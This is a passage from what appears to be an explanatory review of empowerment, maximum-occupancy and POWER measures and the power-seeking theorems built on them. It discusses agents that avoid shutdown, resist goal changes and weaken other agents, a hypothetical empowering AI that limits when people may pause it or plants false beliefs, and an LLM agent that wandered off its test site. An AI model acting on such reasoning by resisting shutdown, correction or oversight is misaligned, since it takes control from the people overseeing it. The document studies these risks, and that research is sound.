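In September 2026, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote extended the principle to agents that can't observe everything. Their agent calculates the value of each combination of an observable state and a belief about what is hidden. They tested it on the 5 × 5 grid with two food sources described earlier, again with β = 0.

The maximum-occupancy agent travelled between the two sources and explored the squares around them. It varied its actions widely when its energy was above about half of the maximum, and headed more directly for food when its energy was lower. It made 13.3 trips between the sources per 1,000 steps, compared with 3.8 for an active-inference agent at a setting where the two survived about as long and chose their actions about as randomly. Randomness in individual actions was evidently not enough to take an agent across the grid.

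Mylonas and Moreno-Bote could make the active-inference agent live longer by making its choices less random, but it then explored less. Across the settings they tried, the spread of its visits fell from the equivalent of about 15 equally used squares to about two. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away. The researchers didn't test it looking ten steps ahead because that would have required comparing nearly 10 million action sequences instead of 3,125. The experiment therefore doesn't show how an empowerment agent would behave if it could take both sources into account.

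In the extended formula, β applies to changes in the agent's beliefs as well as its surroundings. A positive β would reward the agent for going where it can't predict what it will come to believe, which could make it check uncertain food sources even when it isn't hungry. The simulations had β = 0, so the agent's only reason to find out whether a source contained food was to keep itself moving.

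## Is keeping options open the same as seeking power?

An agent that seeks empowerment looks for places where it can choose among many outcomes, and an agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle stays alive so that it can keep acting in varied ways. Neither formula includes a term for power, but researchers who worry about AI systems gaining power over people have defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which sounds much like what these agents seek. If they are the same, an agent built with either drive seeks power.

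### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this definition into a formula, which they call POWER:

POWER(s) = [ (1 − γ) / γ ] · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here R is a possible goal, written as a reward for each state, and V*(s) is the highest return an agent with this goal could expect from state s. E averages over the goals under consideration. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

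To apply this to the four rooms, suppose each thing the screen could show has its own random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The agent knows these values and wants the screen to show something valuable. In the control room, it presses the button for the best of the four states. The highest of N such values is N/(N + 1) on average, so the control room has a POWER of 4/5. In the other rooms the buttons do nothing, so the agent gets whatever comes up, which is worth 1/2 on average. These figures don't depend on the discount factor, because an agent in the control room can press the same button at every step.

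POWER is defined for an agent that acts as well as possible. Turner and colleagues point out that this can give odd results. Some choice of lottery ticket would win the jackpot, but nobody would say a person buying a ticket has the power to win it. They therefore offer a second version, based on the best plan the agent knows. Under this version, an agent in the control room that didn't know which button did what would score only 1/2 for its first press.

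### Why most goals favour more options

Suppose the agent can enter either the blank room or the control room, but not both. It should choose the blank room only if it values 0 more than each of A, B, C and D. If we swap the values of 0 and A in any such goal, A becomes the best outcome, so the agent should choose the control room. Swapping 0 with B, C or D has the same effect. Every goal that favours the blank room therefore has four counterparts that favour the control room. Given any five different values, exactly four-fifths of the ways to assign them to the five outcomes favour the control room.

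Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind. Suppose the futures open to an agent in one state include a copy of all those worth considering in another. Then, for any range of goals, at least half of the ways to shuffle rewards among the states give the first state at least as much POWER as the second.

Another of their theorems concerns agents that care only about average reward over an unlimited future. If such agents could stay in either of two similar sets of states, they tend to end up in the larger one. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding it is better under most goals if there are several other states to stay in. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other possibilities open.

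"At least half" can be a large understatement. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised the original theorem's guarantee from half to three-quarters in a small example. They add that perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

But an agent doesn't always do better by going where it has more POWER. In one example by Turner and colleagues, an agent that goes north can end up in any of three places, while an agent that goes north-east can reach only two of them. The northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern one 2/3, but going north is better for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a detour.

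### Three measures of an open future

For one step ahead, the rooms score as follows. Path entropy assumes that the agent presses buttons at random:

| Room | POWER | Empowerment (bits) | Path entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Static, with a coin | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Static, with an eight-sided die | 1/2 | 0 | 3 |
| Code, before learning the cycle | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Code, after learning the cycle | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
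| Control | 4/5 | 2 | 2 |

POWER, empowerment and path entropy are all higher in the control room than in the blank room because the agent can reach more futures from there. When there is no randomness and the agent chooses once among N outcomes, its POWER is N/(N + 1), and its empowerment and path entropy are both log₂ N. All three rise with N, so in such simple cases an agent that keeps its options open is also seeking power.

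Adding a die to the static room raises path entropy but not POWER or empowerment, because the agent can't choose the result. POWER measures how much an agent could gain from its choices, given some range of goals, while empowerment measures only how reliably those choices affect what happens.

### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Suppose one room has two buttons that always work, and another has four buttons that each work 70% of the time and otherwise produce one of the other three states at random:

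| Room | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two reliable buttons | 0.67 | 1 |
| Four unreliable buttons | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Empowerment strongly favours the reliable buttons, but POWER slightly favours the unreliable ones because they give the agent more outcomes to choose from, as in the earlier prize example. When a button fails, the agent still gets one of the other states, which are worth 0.4 on average, and empowerment does not count this value.

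Empowerment and POWER can also differ over when choices are made. Suppose a screen will show A or B, and then C or D. In one room, the agent's first press settles both, giving A then C or B then D. In another, the agent chooses at each step. Empowerment is 1 bit in both rooms, whether the horizon is one step or two, because it depends only on what the screen can show at the end of the horizon. POWER, averaged over both steps without discounting, is 0.62 in the first room and 0.67 in the second, where the agent can get the outcome it prefers at each step.

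Turner and colleagues use a similar example to argue that POWER is the better measure of control. They accept that empowerment could be adjusted to cover whole paths. Capdepuy's directed information, which counts every observation along the way, gives the first room 1 bit and the second 2 bits.

### Power as a means and as an end

The symmetry argument concerns agents that want power as a means to another goal. Suppose an agent wants the screen to show B, and somebody offers to replace its four buttons with a machine that always shows B. The agent loses nothing by accepting, and if its buttons failed once in a hundred presses, it would prefer the machine. An empowerment maximiser would refuse whether or not its buttons were reliable, because the machine would reduce its empowerment to zero.

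For most agents, power stops being worth seeking once the goal is secure. However, an agent might have a goal it can never fully achieve, such as winning as many chess games as possible, or might keep gathering resources to protect what it has achieved. Even then, how much power it seeks depends on the goal.

An agent that doesn't yet know what it will want also has reason to collect options, but each additional option is worth less than the one before. If the values of outcomes are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, going from 4 options to 8 raises the expected value of the best one by 0.09, while going from 4,000 to 8,000 raises it by about 0.0001. An empowerment maximiser gains exactly 1 bit each time, so it would give up as much to double a large range of options as to double a small one, as long as it could still tell the outcomes apart.

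The empowerment maximiser also has a lasting reason to avoid being switched off. In the control room, it would lose 2 bits for every step it spent switched off, however long it had already been in the room. An agent seeking information gain in the code room would lose nothing by being switched off after the third step.

### Options that nobody uses

Someone might reply that such an agent would be fairly harmless because it would collect options and never use them. A hiker who seeks potential empowerment stays on the peak, and a car that seeks it stays parked with a full tank. An agent that could destroy a city but never had a reason to would be less dangerous than one whose goal required it.

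This is a fair point about what the agent would do with its power, but how it gets and keeps that power can also harm people. Nobody else can use the fuel in the parked car. An agent with a goal will at least spend resources on that goal, and may trade them for something it needs more. An agent that values options for their own sake loses something whenever it spends or shares them, unless it gains at least as many in return. It would also have reason to stop people from taking those options away.

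Shah and colleagues hypothesise that a small outside signal could direct a group of agents with high empowerment towards goals the group could not otherwise reach. A designer could therefore let the agents build up options first and give them a task later. Shah and colleagues haven't tested this method. If it works, an agent that has never used its options could still become dangerous as soon as somebody with bad intentions gave it a goal.

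### Other agents as noise

So far the agent has been alone. Shah and colleagues studied what happens when several agents maximise empowerment at the same time. In their model, each agent's actions are a signal that it sends into its own future, and the actions of other agents interfere with that signal. For a single measurement, their formula becomes

E = ½ log₂ [ 1 + signal / (noise + interference) ]

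The three terms are variances, which measure how widely each influence spreads the outcome. With a signal of 15, noise of 1 and no interference, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. If another agent adds interference of 4, empowerment falls to 1 bit. To get back to 2 bits, the agent would need a signal five times as strong, or it could stop the other agent from interfering. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore has a reason to weaken others, though Shah and colleagues don't claim that their agents look for ways to do so.

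The researchers first simulated two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent could twist only its own hinge, and its empowerment measured its control over its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the two had similar strength, they could both reach the upright position together. Each had high empowerment there, but generally less than a stronger agent had when it dominated. Cooperation therefore seems to have depended on neither agent being strong enough to dominate, not on concern for the other.

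The second simulation was a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. Without any further control, they all ended up moving in the same direction, and their average empowerment fell as each lost the ability to choose its own heading. When the agents also steered to maximise their own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, though the agents stayed close to one another.

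Here too, the result depends heavily on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues compare their flock with a 2019 model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, in which each agent tries to keep as many different future views of its neighbours as possible. Those agents stay together and move in the same direction. A drive to keep options open can therefore produce either conformity or division, depending on which options the agents try to preserve.

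The control room shows why sharing is hard. Suppose a visitor presses a random button after the agent on half of all steps. The agent's choice then appears on the screen only 62.5% of the time, and its empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.45. The agent could get back to 2 bits by locking the visitor out or by getting the visitor to follow its instructions, and if it only maximizes empowerment, it has no reason to prefer one method to the other.

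If the agent and the visitor both wanted the screen to show B, they would have no conflict. Two agents that each want to decide what appears can't resolve their conflict by agreeing on what the screen should show. When they choose their buttons independently, the amounts of information they each send to the screen total at most 2 bits, so more influence for one leaves less for the other.

However, people can have power without competing for it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the order, because none of them uses it against the others. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power for itself would also try to disempower others. Turner and colleagues say the same question about POWER still has no formal answer.

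### Measuring control in language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how much control AI agents had while they browsed websites and used software tools. Their method trains two networks together on records of what the agents saw and did. One network converts the agent's current observation, with or without its action, into a list of numbers, and the other converts a later observation into a second list. The method compares the lists to score how well the later observation fits the current situation, both with the action and without it. The difference between the two scores shows how much the action affected what came later. This measures effective rather than potential empowerment, and it uses no information about the agent's task or whether the agent succeeded.

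In two simple text games, the empowerment estimates closely followed the exact values (correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). Without the instruction to reason step by step before acting, the agents' empowerment fell sharply, from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in one of the games. On three of four simulated websites, models with more empowerment tended to do better at their tasks. The link was much weaker across all four websites combined, with a correlation of 0.39.

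The exceptions show how control can differ from competence. On a copy of Reddit, one model left the test site in about 40% of its attempts and browsed external websites, which raised its estimated empowerment but didn't help it complete its tasks. In a customer-service test where every model nearly always failed, smaller models invented invalid commands and got back many different error messages, which the method counted as influence.

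Measuring variety alone worked even less well. Across the customer-service tests, the entropy of the states a model visited correlated with its reward at −0.71, because more capable models used fewer different commands. Empowerment correlated with reward at +0.71. These figures come from only three models on two kinds of task, but they fit the comparison of the rooms, where path entropy rewards variety that the agent doesn't control.

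Song and colleagues also ran 182 website tasks in which an agent first had to find a password and log in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, did so in 137. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative figure reflects estimation error. The researchers suggest that a monitor could use jumps in estimated empowerment to detect when an agent gains access to something important, even if nobody had listed that kind of access in advance.

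A jump of this kind doesn't show that the agent wanted power. Its instructions included the location of the login details, which it needed for its assigned task. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is power-seeking. To find out if this agent was, researchers would have to check whether it gathered more control than its task required.

### What the theorems leave unproved

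Turner and colleagues caution that their theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The results cover agents that act optimally in finite worlds they can fully observe, while real agents learn imperfect policies and often can't observe everything that matters. The theorems also rely on counting the ways a goal's rewards can be rearranged among states, but people don't choose an AI's goals by picking one of those arrangements at random.

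Thorstad (2024) develops this last point in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He argues that if most conceivable goals favour power, designers need to use some judgement, but they won't necessarily fail. He also objects that the theorems use simple models in which agents have no moral understanding, even though the agents they are meant to describe would be clever enough to overpower humanity.

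Dmitri Gallow's 2024 paper on instrumental divergence raises a different doubt. As Thorstad reports, Gallow finds that if we assume little about an agent's designers, we can expect it to favour only keeping its options open, keeping its current goals and leaving less of the future to chance, not gaining power in general. But an agent's empowerment rises with both the number of its options and how reliably its choices determine what happens, so these tendencies include much of what an empowerment maximiser seeks. An agent that maximised path entropy, by contrast, would often favour leaving more of the future to chance.

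Gallow also warns that some definitions of power can make the claim trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends without sacrificing anything, then of course it is useful. Tarsney quotes this warning but thinks even simple definitions have interesting consequences. He defines power by the range of probabilities an agent could give to different outcomes. If one situation offers every option another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, almost any agent would choose it and accept at least a small risk to get there.

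Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can then predict what most agents will prefer in every case. His proof uses a choice like this one, with ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should take the first option to rule out the disaster, while an agent that cares about only one outcome should take the second to make that outcome more likely.

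Numerical measures always give an answer, but here the answers differ. Empowerment is slightly higher for ruling an outcome out (0.15 bits against 0.13). POWER, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, is slightly higher for making one more likely (0.57 against 0.55). We can't predict a particular agent's choice from either measure without knowing its goal.

The uncertainty shrinks when one option gives the agent almost complete control over what happens. Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power would tempt most agents unless they already had good prospects or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. He thinks the general argument may predict very little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and nobody can control everything. How much the argument predicts therefore depends largely on how far ahead of everyone else an AI could get.

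Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people often infer too much from the claim that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The claim may be true, but it doesn't follow that agents would pursue power, and still less that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might likewise have values that outweigh the usefulness of power.

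As evidence that AI systems can weigh such values, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This shows that it could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent would act if it could carry the plan out.

Much of this dispute doesn't apply to an agent driven only by empowerment, because it seeks control by design, whether or not a random goal would lead to the same behavior. It also has no concern for fairness or other people to limit the control it seeks. How much control it would seek still depends on what its designers count as an outcome. The agent that Ji and colleagues rewarded for control over a ball needed to control other things only as a means to controlling the ball. If it could tell apart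 only the 576 squares of its arena, its empowerment could never exceed 9.2 bits. An agent rewarded for control over everything it could observe would have a much higher limit, which it could raise by building more sensors.

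## Giving the drive another target: agents that empower people

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has no reason to leave control to anyone else. But the formula can also be applied to another person's actions, so designers could reward an agent for that person's empowerment, meaning how much information her actions can send into her future.

Suppose a woman stands in the control room and a machine can press the buttons after her. A machine rewarded for her empowerment would leave the buttons alone and repair any that failed. It also would not keep the screen on B for her, even if B was all she wanted to see, because her presses would then have no effect on the screen.

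### A replacement for Asimov's laws

In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed in 2017 that empowerment could replace these three laws. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes their proposal as a combination of the person's empowerment, the robot's own empowerment, and the influence of the person's actions on the robot. An earlier design for companions in computer games used the companion's influence on the player rather than the reverse.

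The three quantities roughly match the three laws. An injury usually reduces what a person can do, a robot that follows her orders gives her influence over it, and a broken robot can do nothing. But pain that left all her options open wouldn't count as harm. Designers would also have to decide how much of one quantity to give up for another.

### Cannell's argument

In 2022, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued that a safe AI wouldn't need to learn human values in detail if it empowered people. Almost everyone would benefit from more health, wealth and knowledge, whatever they wanted to do with them. Cannell claims that at least one of these statements must be true:

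1. Instrumental convergence is false.
2. Approximating empowerment is not useful to an advanced AI.
3. An advanced AI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. The difference between a selfish and an altruistic AI comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

He rejects the first three. He considers instrumental convergence well supported, and adds that it would be good news for safety if it were false. If it is true, an AI that plans far ahead should find approximations of empowerment useful. It will also need to predict other agents, and can adapt much of its model of itself to do so. That leaves the fourth statement, which means developers could make an AI altruistic by applying the same calculation to people.

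All four statements could still be false. An AI might understand people and know how to increase their options, but altruism might also require caring about what happens to them afterwards. According to instrumental convergence, power is valuable as a means to other things, and someone who is only ever given power never gets those things.

Cannell accepts that some human values, mainly sex, differ from empowerment. He expects these values to change most as people move beyond biology, so he thinks fixing them in an AI could be disastrous. One critic replied that these values also determine whether the distant future is worth having. We might accept that they will change and still care how they change.

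### What people want besides options

The critic also objected that people want fun and relief from suffering for their own sake. Evolution may have given us these desires because they tended to increase our options, but that isn't why we want fun or relief. An AI that maximised someone's long-term empowerment would never have her spend $100 on a good meal, because she could do more with the money later.

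Cannell accepts this for the short term. He suggests that an AI could learn people's short-term values directly and rely on empowerment for the rest. He expects short-term values to be much easier to learn than long-term ones. The compromise is sensible, but it gives up part of the original claim. Designers would also have to decide where the short term ends. If they set the limit too early, the AI will plan too little, and if too late, it will keep telling people to save.

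People also make commitments that reduce their options, as when a tourist boards a submarine or a protester asks to be tied to a tree. Another critic asked what an empowering AI would do if someone chose to die after 500 full years of life. Cannell replied that it would try to prevent this, and that any properly aligned AI would too. He imagines a man who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour, and argues that the man's earlier self would have wanted protection. That is a good reason to treat the tumour, but it doesn't settle the case of someone whose wish to die has no such cause.

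### Changing people, and gaining power for them

An empowering AI might find it easier to change a person than her surroundings. It could make her less interested in friends, games and sex so that she spent more time gaining resources. Cannell thinks an AI would at first gain more by improving itself, and that a superhuman AI could more easily make someone rich than brainwash her into making herself rich. He accepts that it might eventually try to alter people's minds, but expects most such changes to be in their long-term interest.

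His reply concerns which method would be more efficient. If brainwashing became the more efficient one, empowerment alone would give the AI no reason to avoid it. We could also say that the change was in the person's interest only if we judged her interests by her future options, which is what the critics dispute.

The AI would also need power of its own before it could give people much. Cannell agrees that a selfish AI and an altruistic one would follow similar plans at first, and that people would struggle to tell them apart by what they said or did. If developers wrongly specified whose empowerment counted, they might not notice until the AI was powerful. Cannell suggests testing AIs in simulations where the selfish and altruistic plans would diverge sooner.

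Another objection is that people can have empowerment they don't know how to use. A critic imagined a machine that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. In the control room, the machine could secretly rewire the four buttons before every press. Each button would still lead to a different state, so a machine that had access to the wiring would calculate 2 bits of empowerment for her. But she would get the state she wanted only a quarter of the time.

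### Helping without knowing the goal

Du and colleagues tested human empowerment as a reward in a simulated grid. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and a helper could move them but didn't know where the person wanted to go. Some helpers tried to infer the goal from the person's movements, while others maximised the number of different positions that the person and the blocks could reach. The table shows how often the person reached the goal over 100 trials:

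| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one correct | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90% | 50% |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 100% |

The helpers that inferred goals failed when they put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside it and gave the helper no further clues. The empowerment helper avoided this mistake, but the person took longer to reach the goal, averaging 4.8 steps from the centre, compared with 2.57 when a goal-inferring helper had two candidate goals, one of them correct.

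Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. An AI copilot could override the player's controls but wasn't given the site's location. Players made 50 attempts with each of two copilots. They landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also received a reward based on empowerment. The second copilot kept the craft slower and steadier.

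Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so the reward measured how widely the craft's final position varied across ten random continuations. This was closer to measuring variety than the player's control. The players found parts of the task easier with this copilot, but they didn't report significantly more control after correction for the number of questions asked.

When the researchers gave the empowerment reward too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would have reduced the craft's possible movements. Cannell attributes this to a short planning horizon. If the craft had limited fuel and a long mission on the ground, an AI that looked far enough ahead would land. He also cites an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant with a short horizon blocked another agent's way into a narrow tunnel, although there was a reward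 at the end. With a longer horizon, it moved out of the way. Looking further ahead helps only if more options lie beyond the landing or the tunnel, so the assistant would still get in the way of someone who simply wants to be in the tunnel.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. The assistant learns to maximise how much information the person's actions carry about later states, both now and further ahead. It outperformed earlier methods on simple benchmarks and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

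They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment puts a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state, tends to choose better actions, and has goals spread evenly over all possible states. The last assumption is very strong. A cook doesn't want every arrangement of the kitchen equally often, so an assistant could give her many new options she would never use.

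### An assistant that stops at decisions

Programming assistants often write too much. A programmer accepts a long suggestion and then has to fix the part where the assistant guessed wrong. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to complete predictable code and to stop when the programmer had a real choice to make.

Their method, Empower, starts with a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely the following text is. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation that satisfies

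− log₂ p(continuation | program so far) < η

With η = 4, the whole continuation must have a probability above 1/16. Someone's next piece of code can't carry more information about the future than there is uncertainty about what she will write. If her next piece of code is nearly certain, writing it herself gives her almost no influence, so the assistant may as well write it.

However, unpredictable choices don't always matter. The name a programmer gives a variable may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. The method can therefore identify some choices that don't matter, but not which unpredictable ones do. It also doesn't plan how to increase the programmer's options later, so it gives little evidence about what a powerful AI with that goal would do.

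Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants on 554 competitive programming problems, with another language model simulating the programmer. Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained simply to continue the code. The model that simulated the programmer had also generated the programs used for training, so a test with people was needed.

Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant had no special training and stopped after 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

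| | Empower | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the participants, 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant (p = 0.015), and 61% found its suggestions more relevant, though the difference in relevance could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Judging from the averages, participants accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. People evidently liked being interrupted less, but these measures don't show whether they solved more problems.

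Ellis and colleagues warn that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, which would make it a general power-seeking agent. They think their own methods avoid this risk by focusing on collaboration with people.

### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that empowers one person may take control away from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in simulated 5 × 5 grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, and boxes that could block the way. The user and the bystander each moved towards a goal square and got a new goal on reaching it. The assistant learned to help only the user.

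The researchers measured the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps and added it up over each episode. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this total was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant and trained the assistants with two different objectives. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment:

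| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Greater ability didn't always lead to more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The objective mattered little for the assistants that could move only nearby boxes, but a lot for the others.

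The assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander when the user was nearby. The researchers think these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise, much as an agent maximising its own empowerment might treat other agents. The assistants that maximised the user's empowerment already assumed the bystander would move at random, so they had less reason to freeze the bystander.

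In other layouts, an assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because moving the box wouldn't help the user. This counts as disempowerment partly because an assistant acting at random might have freed the bystander. The percentages therefore include failures to help as well as interference, and they don't show how much control the bystanders lost.

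The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In a separate set of 110 layouts, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer goals. Weighting both people's empowerment equally is also a choice about whose control matters, and the assistant would need to know what every bystander could do.

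### A fair total

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) list the properties they want the objective to have, then work out which formulas satisfy them. The objective starts with what people can achieve and combines this across goals, people and time.

The AI doesn't try to find out what a person currently wants. For every goal g that she might have, it uses a model of human behaviour to estimate C(g), the probability that she would attain it, discounted for delay. Her individual power is

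I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over her possible goals. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, because the researchers require that a choice between two certain outcomes should count for more than a choice between two coin tosses. They suggest ζ = 2. For a single press in the control room, with one goal for each state and no discounting, this gives:

| Buttons | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
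|---|---|---|
| Four reliable ones | 2 | 2 |
| Four that work 70% of the time | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Four reliable ones, secretly rewired | 2 | −2 |

The new measure handles the rewired buttons much better, because it depends on what the woman could achieve with what she knows. But the AI then needs an accurate model of her knowledge and behaviour. Someone also has to decide which goals to include, and splitting one kind of goal into many variants would give that kind more influence on the total.

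To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham require that a transfer from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should raise the total, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. They also require that some losses to one person should be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up for. Together with their other conditions, this leads to

P = − log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

This sum runs over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total is −0.09. The total can't rise above 0 while the second person has no power, however much the first gains.

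The last step covers time and uncertainty:

L = − log₂ E[ ( Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ) )^ρ ]

Here γ discounts the future and E averages over what might happen. Positive η and ρ put heavy weight on periods when people have little power and on futures that turn out badly. The AI usually chooses actions that lead to a higher L, but not always the highest. Heitzig and Potham prefer this softer form of maximisation because the formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

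If designers apply the formula for P to a changing population, every birth lowers P, even if the child will have plenty of power and nobody else loses any. This happens because each additional person adds a positive term to the sum inside the logarithm. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings, but they don't resolve them.

### Predicted behaviour

In Heitzig and Potham's small mathematical models, an AI that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, but their own AI would stop when extra options caused too many mistakes. If someone's tendency to choose correctly has strength β, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 when β = 3 and ζ = 2. With 19 options, that person would choose the one they wanted only 53% of the time, so the AI would tolerate many mistakes to give people more variety.

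The AI would also ask for confirmation before carrying out some orders. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%. If the AI obeys immediately, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. If it asks once for confirmation and starts again when the answers disagree, this rises to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly by adding delay and another chance of a mistake.

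The AI would make binding commitments where possible, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. Heitzig and Potham also expect it to follow useful social norms and usually divide resources equally, though they haven't analysed these cases as fully.

An AI that aims to empower people would usually let them pause it but stop them from destroying it, because it expects to keep empowering them. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI keeps its pause button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven when she can. If its help were worth 20 bits instead of 10, the same approximation would roughly halve this limit, so the more people relied on the AI, the less willing it would be to let them pause it.

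Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might break down or start working against people. This should discourage it from letting people become too dependent on it, but the AI could still gain power faster than people do, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such behaviour would be undesirable when it increases people's total power. Their predictions are theoretical so far, and they call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

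## Would an agent free to choose its goals adopt one of these drives?

Developers chose the drive in every design described so far, including those that empower people. A more capable agent might be able to rewrite its own goals. It could then keep the ones it had, adopt curiosity or empowerment, or pick something else. To choose, it would need some standard for comparing goals, and its choice would depend largely on where that standard came from.

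### An agent that already has goals

An agent that already has a goal would judge any new goal by it. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. If the agent foresaw this, its love of books would lead it to try to prevent the change. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that a chess robot would resist even a change that made it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

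By the same reasoning, the robot should refuse to start valuing learning for its own sake, although it may have good reason to study. Suppose it has time for 1,000 games and would win half of them without studying. If it gives up 100 games to study and its win rate rises to 70%, it wins 630 games instead of 500. If studying for another 100 games' worth of time would raise the rate only to 72%, it would win 576, so it should stop after the first 100, though a robot that valued learning for its own sake might continue. Bostrom notes that the argument for keeping goals applies only to final goals, and that an agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more.

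Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions, and some could lead an agent to adopt a new drive. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to make promoting a marketer's products one of its goals. A defeated system would rather keep some of its goals than lose everything, so a chess robot threatened with shutdown might agree to start valuing learning if it could still play some chess. Bostrom points out that someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it. He suggests that such a person may already want to be someone who cares about another for their own sake. In all these cases the reason for the change comes from the agent's present goals, so we can't predict what it would adopt without knowing those goals.

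The argument also establishes only a tendency, since Gallow finds a bias toward keeping current goals and not a guarantee, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together. The same point applies to keeping goals. An assistant that valued both finishing its reports and doing what its users asked could have good reason to accept a new goal from them.

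An agent built to seek information gain would have the same reason to keep that goal, but only while it still expected to learn something. This limit also applies to its reason to stay switched on.

### An agent unsure what it will want

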